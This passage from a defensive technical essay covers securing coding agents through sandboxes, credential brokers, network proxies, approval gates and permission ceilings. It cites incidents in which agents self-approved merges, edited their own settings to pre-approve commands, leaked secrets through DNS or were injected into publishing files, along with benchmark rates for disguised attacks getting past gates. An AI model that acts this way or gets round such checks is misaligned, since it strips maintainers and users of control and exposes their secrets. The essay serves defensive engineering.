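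*Aegis OS* (2026) describes a working combination of broker and proxy. On Linux, its sandbox contains none of the credential files in the user's home folder, even those in unusual places. The proxy inserts the real token only if the request's path matches the permitted one and the request's contents pass a check. Each sandbox must also present its own random token to the proxy, so one agent can't impersonate another. But a hostile package inside a sandbox could presumably present that sandbox's token too.

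Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an agent could also leak the key it uses to contact its own model, and that hackers tried to steal such keys in a March 2026 attack on the LiteLLM software library. The calendar worker doesn't need this key because the harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox.

The comparison with OpenSSH no longer holds when the credential authorises a push, because the broker can protect the token and still push a sabotaged fix.

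The repository may contain secrets too, and Eisenach and colleagues warn that an agent with read access to a key can copy it into a file it is allowed to push. The change gate can scan for secrets but will miss some, so it is safer to give the tests fake credentials.

### Network access: downloading before the code arrives

Chromium's Site Isolation keeps secrets away from pages that might leak them, and L3M does something similar for builds. Its download stage can use the network but can read only public lockfiles. The build stage can read the source code, but neither it nor any later stage has network access. If a package is missing, L3M treats this as an error in the plan and doesn't reconnect.

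The calendar program's source is already public, so leaking it would do no harm. Cutting off the network during the tests is still useful, because it prevents a hostile package from downloading more code or attacking other computers.

The comparison with browsers doesn't hold for package registries. Chromium can give each site its own process, but a registry serves packages from thousands of unrelated authors at one address. The proxy can confirm that a package came from the registry but not that it is safe to run. A lockfile limits the risk to versions somebody has already chosen, so a maintainer should look closely at any fix that adds a package. Tests that need a live service won't work offline, so the project has to write a substitute for the service or allow network access to it.

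A network rule also has to work in practice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that test machines described to Claude as offline had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed, and Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

The harness should therefore check the boundary from inside. Before each session, a small program in the sandbox can try connections that the policy forbids, and the harness can refuse to start if any succeeds. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in Claude Code that let secrets leave through domain-name lookups. In another case, injected text got the coding agent Devin to publish its whole file system through a tool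 meant for testing web servers. The check should cover name lookups and incoming connections as well as ordinary outgoing traffic.

### Write access: somebody else will run the code

An attacker who controls an image decoder can only produce a wrong picture, but one who controls a coding agent can tamper with a program that people with more rights than the agent will run. The worker's sandbox does not protect a maintainer who tries the calendar fix on a laptop, the release job that builds the program with publishing credentials after the merge, or the users who then install it.

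This can also happen on the developer's own computer. It accounts for almost all the escapes from Cursor, Codex and other coding agents that *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack in which Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp edited its own settings file to approve commands in advance.

GitHub's safe outputs fit this need best because the agent only proposes a change and a separate job makes it. They work well for small, structured outputs that ordinary code can check, but that code can't show that a patch is safe. The change gate can at least refuse changes to workflow files, build scripts and the lockfile unless a maintainer has asked for them. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes coding agents in production use, also keeps database migrations and payment or permission logic outside the agents' authority.

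L3M has a stricter rule that no party may both write bytes and run them. Operating systems apply a similar rule to memory, where a page can be writable or executable but not both. In L3M, a writer edits the file, a gate records a hash of the exact bytes it approves, and an executor runs only those bytes. For example, an agent can edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, but can't run it until a person approves it. The approval also covers the scripts the Makefile calls, and any later edit cancels the approval.

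If this rule applied everywhere, the calendar worker couldn't test its own edits, and testing is how coding agents find most of their mistakes. In L3M's example for software builds, one agent writes and compiles the code, and a second agent has the right to run the result. But compiling can itself run code, as Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge, so the build sandbox still has to restrict what the first agent's code can do.

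For the calendar agent, it makes more sense to apply the rule at the point where rights increase. The worker can run any code in a sandbox that contains nothing worth stealing, but no job with access to secrets should run the commit until a maintainer has approved that exact version.

### What L3M proves and what it costs

L3M's developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved, for instance, that an agent can't give a new sub-agent more rights than the agent has, apart from certain defined additions. The proofs cover individual checks and don't establish that a whole session is safe or that a patch is correct. Users also have to set up arrangements such as the separate builder and runner themselves.

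Eisenach and colleagues measured the cost on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Every harness used Claude Opus 5 and had three attempts at each task:

| Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell, no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |

Removing the shell reduced L3M's successes by about a third. The gap between Claude Code and L3M is harder to interpret because L3M's developers hadn't tuned it, its sandboxed shell had no network access, and they chose tasks that Claude Code had typically finished within an hour. They ran no attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much security L3M gained in return for the lost performance.

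To reduce approval prompts, L3M also has a second model review each shell call. The reviewer can suggest a safer tool, and a person decides only if the two models still disagree, which happened in 2.4% of reviewed calls. Review increased the number of model calls by about 85% but didn't noticeably change the success rate.

### Whose approval counts

A maintainer's review protects the main branch only if the agent can't submit that review itself. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where agents worked through people's own GitHub accounts. Agent sessions submitted approvals in the author's name, and 71 merges into the main branch had no other approval. On another occasion, an agent merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds, before the first check on the new versions had started.

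The calendar agent therefore needs its own account. GitHub can also require someone other than the person who pushed the latest change to approve it.

*TLA-Verus* (2026) describes a gate that resembles OpenSSH's monitor. An agent that writes mathematical proofs has no direct access to the repository's files and pushes through a gatekeeper's user account. A script owned by root lets the main branch advance only to a commit that has passed mechanical checks and a review. The gate suits proofs because software can check them, but tests give much weaker evidence about an ordinary patch, especially if the agent also wrote the tests.

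### A four-role gate tested on 313 cases

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how much a policy gate helps. A planner drafts an action, and the gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once. Jing added both limits after earlier versions failed in testing. In one of them, an attacker could get a file approved, replace its contents and then run it. GitHub's "safe to test" labels have the same weakness.

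The benchmark has 54 ordinary tasks and 259 dangerous commands, attacks and deliberate faults. The main results come from 117 commands disguised to get past the rules:

| Protection | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| A gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that the four roles had missed, so a harness developer who builds the gate without the sandbox would lose much of the benefit.

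The full design also blocked 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. Jing first counted 11, but five were harmless reads that the simulation had treated as writes. Jing traces the remaining six to the gate allowing work in the temporary folder when the sandbox didn't. Using one list of permitted folders for both should prevent this.

The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 attacks against the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect. The close match is misleading because the simulation hadn't predicted that any of those five would succeed. One of them deleted a file outside the workspace because the real sandbox didn't restrict deletions on other drives.

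Jing worked alone on one Windows computer and wrote both the defence and the attacks. The study leaves out supply-chain attacks, which the calendar agent risks every time it installs a package. The attacks in the study were dangerous commands, so the results don't measure how often a gate would pass a sabotaged patch.

Jing also told three models to require approval before doing anything dangerous, but by Jing's count, 94.7% of disguised attacks got through. Jing treated a model's request for confirmation as permission, so the figure exaggerates the failure if a careful person is there to answer.

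### When nobody knows what the agent will need

All these designs require somebody to decide the agent's rights beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this is much harder for an agent than for an ordinary program. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare them with the code. An agent has no fixed program to examine, and the permissions it needs depend on what the user asks for.

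In their example, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. The harness could clear the agent's context, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the harness keeps the context, it has to choose new permissions when the context already contains untrusted text.

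The calendar bug could raise the same problem. The fault may be in a date library that another team maintains, and nobody could have known that from the bug report. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires, but says that this minimum is often not known in advance.

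One response is to predict the permissions from the task's description. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested two models on 100 tasks from an invented company:

| Model | Tasks given too much | Tasks missing something |
|---|---|---|
| A small model trained for the job | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with six examples | 42% | 11% |

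The small model, combined with limits for each department, removed 84.4% of the risk-weighted unnecessary exposure that comes from granting every permission. Department limits alone removed 27.9%. Removing permissions that a task needed also raises these scores. Neither model met Noyan's own standard for use, which required that fewer than 10% of tasks lack a permission they needed.

The method is also a poor fit for public bug reports. Noyan warns that the predictor will grant too much if an attacker has influenced the task description, and with a public bug report, a stranger writes that description.

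### Setting a ceiling for each kind of task

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, proposes setting an upper limit on an agent's access instead of predicting exactly what it will need. In Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, somebody writes a template for each kind of task. For the calendar project, the template might allow a run to read one repository, download listed packages, push one branch and open one pull request.

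When a run starts, the harness grants the agent only the rights that the template allows and that the person or service starting the run also has. The agent's credential expires when the task ends, and the agent can never gain rights during the run. If the fault is in another team's library, the agent has to stop and report this, and a maintainer can authorise a new task in a fresh sandbox.

A harness can also take away an agent's tools during a run, before the agent reads private data. Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet. In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment company's report with a firm's accounts. The harness holds back the report until it has closed the agent's connections to the payment company. An injected note in the accounts then tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support request, but the agent can no longer send one. A harness could combine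 the Trust Ratchet with Dongol's method, which removes tools before the agent reads hostile text.

After many runs, a person can check the logs for permissions that went unused and refusals that caused failures, then adjust the template for future tasks. This needs judgment, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency.

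This answers much of the objection well, because it only requires a limit on what the agent may do when it fixes a bug, not a prediction of which file it will edit. Some legitimate runs will fail, and Silverlock gives no measurements of how many.

People may also write templates that are too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more rights than they needed. Agents don't reliably compensate by choosing tools with only the access they need. In another study the paper cites, 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

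Silverlock acknowledges several other gaps. An attacker may control an approved destination, or find a connection that bypasses the harness and the proxy. Agents that serve several people are even harder to secure. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures but Bob isn't, and an agent summarises a discussion using Alice's access. If Bob then asks about the discussion, the agent may reveal the figures. Limiting the agent to what both are allowed to see makes it less useful to Alice. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can yet build a complete solution.

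A ceiling also doesn't make the code any safer. Permission to push one branch is enough to propose a sabotaged calendar fix.

### An order for retrofitting an existing harness

A team with a working agent can add these protections in stages:

1. **Protect the repository.** Give the agent its own account, and require a person's approval of the latest commit before a merge. GitHub enforces these rules, so the team doesn't have to change the harness, and they hold even if an attacker controls it.
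2. **Replace the developer's credentials.** A short-lived token for one repository limits the damage from every weakness that remains. Silverlock suggests starting with one narrow agent, such as a bot that opens pull requests.
3. **Log before restricting.** Record tool calls, network destinations and changed files, so that the new rules don't block ordinary work. Test the log with several agents running at once. Jing's early version lost 9.7% of its records with two simultaneous writers and 31.3% with eight.
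4. **Move commands into a sandbox.** Keep the harness and the user's home folder outside it. This has to come before the broker and the gate, because code that shares a machine with their checks may be able to interfere with them.
5. **Restrict the network.** Send all traffic through a proxy that blocks unlisted addresses, and test it from inside the sandbox. The proxy depends on the sandbox to stop programs from going around it.
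6. **Add the broker and the change gate.** The worker can now lose its last token and its ability to push. This takes more engineering, because the team has to redirect every tool that logs in to another service.
7. **Separate the reader from the planner.** This step comes last because it can make the agent much worse at fixing bugs, as Jacob and colleagues found. A team whose agent reads only its own members' reports may reasonably skip it.

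Unlike an RLBox conversion, this order gives useful protection from the start, because GitHub can enforce the first two steps immediately.

After each step, the team should run attacks that would do real damage if they worked, using decoy files and accounts. Jing found four faults this way and none by reviewing the design. One made the gate reject every request of certain kinds, so the fault looked like strict security.
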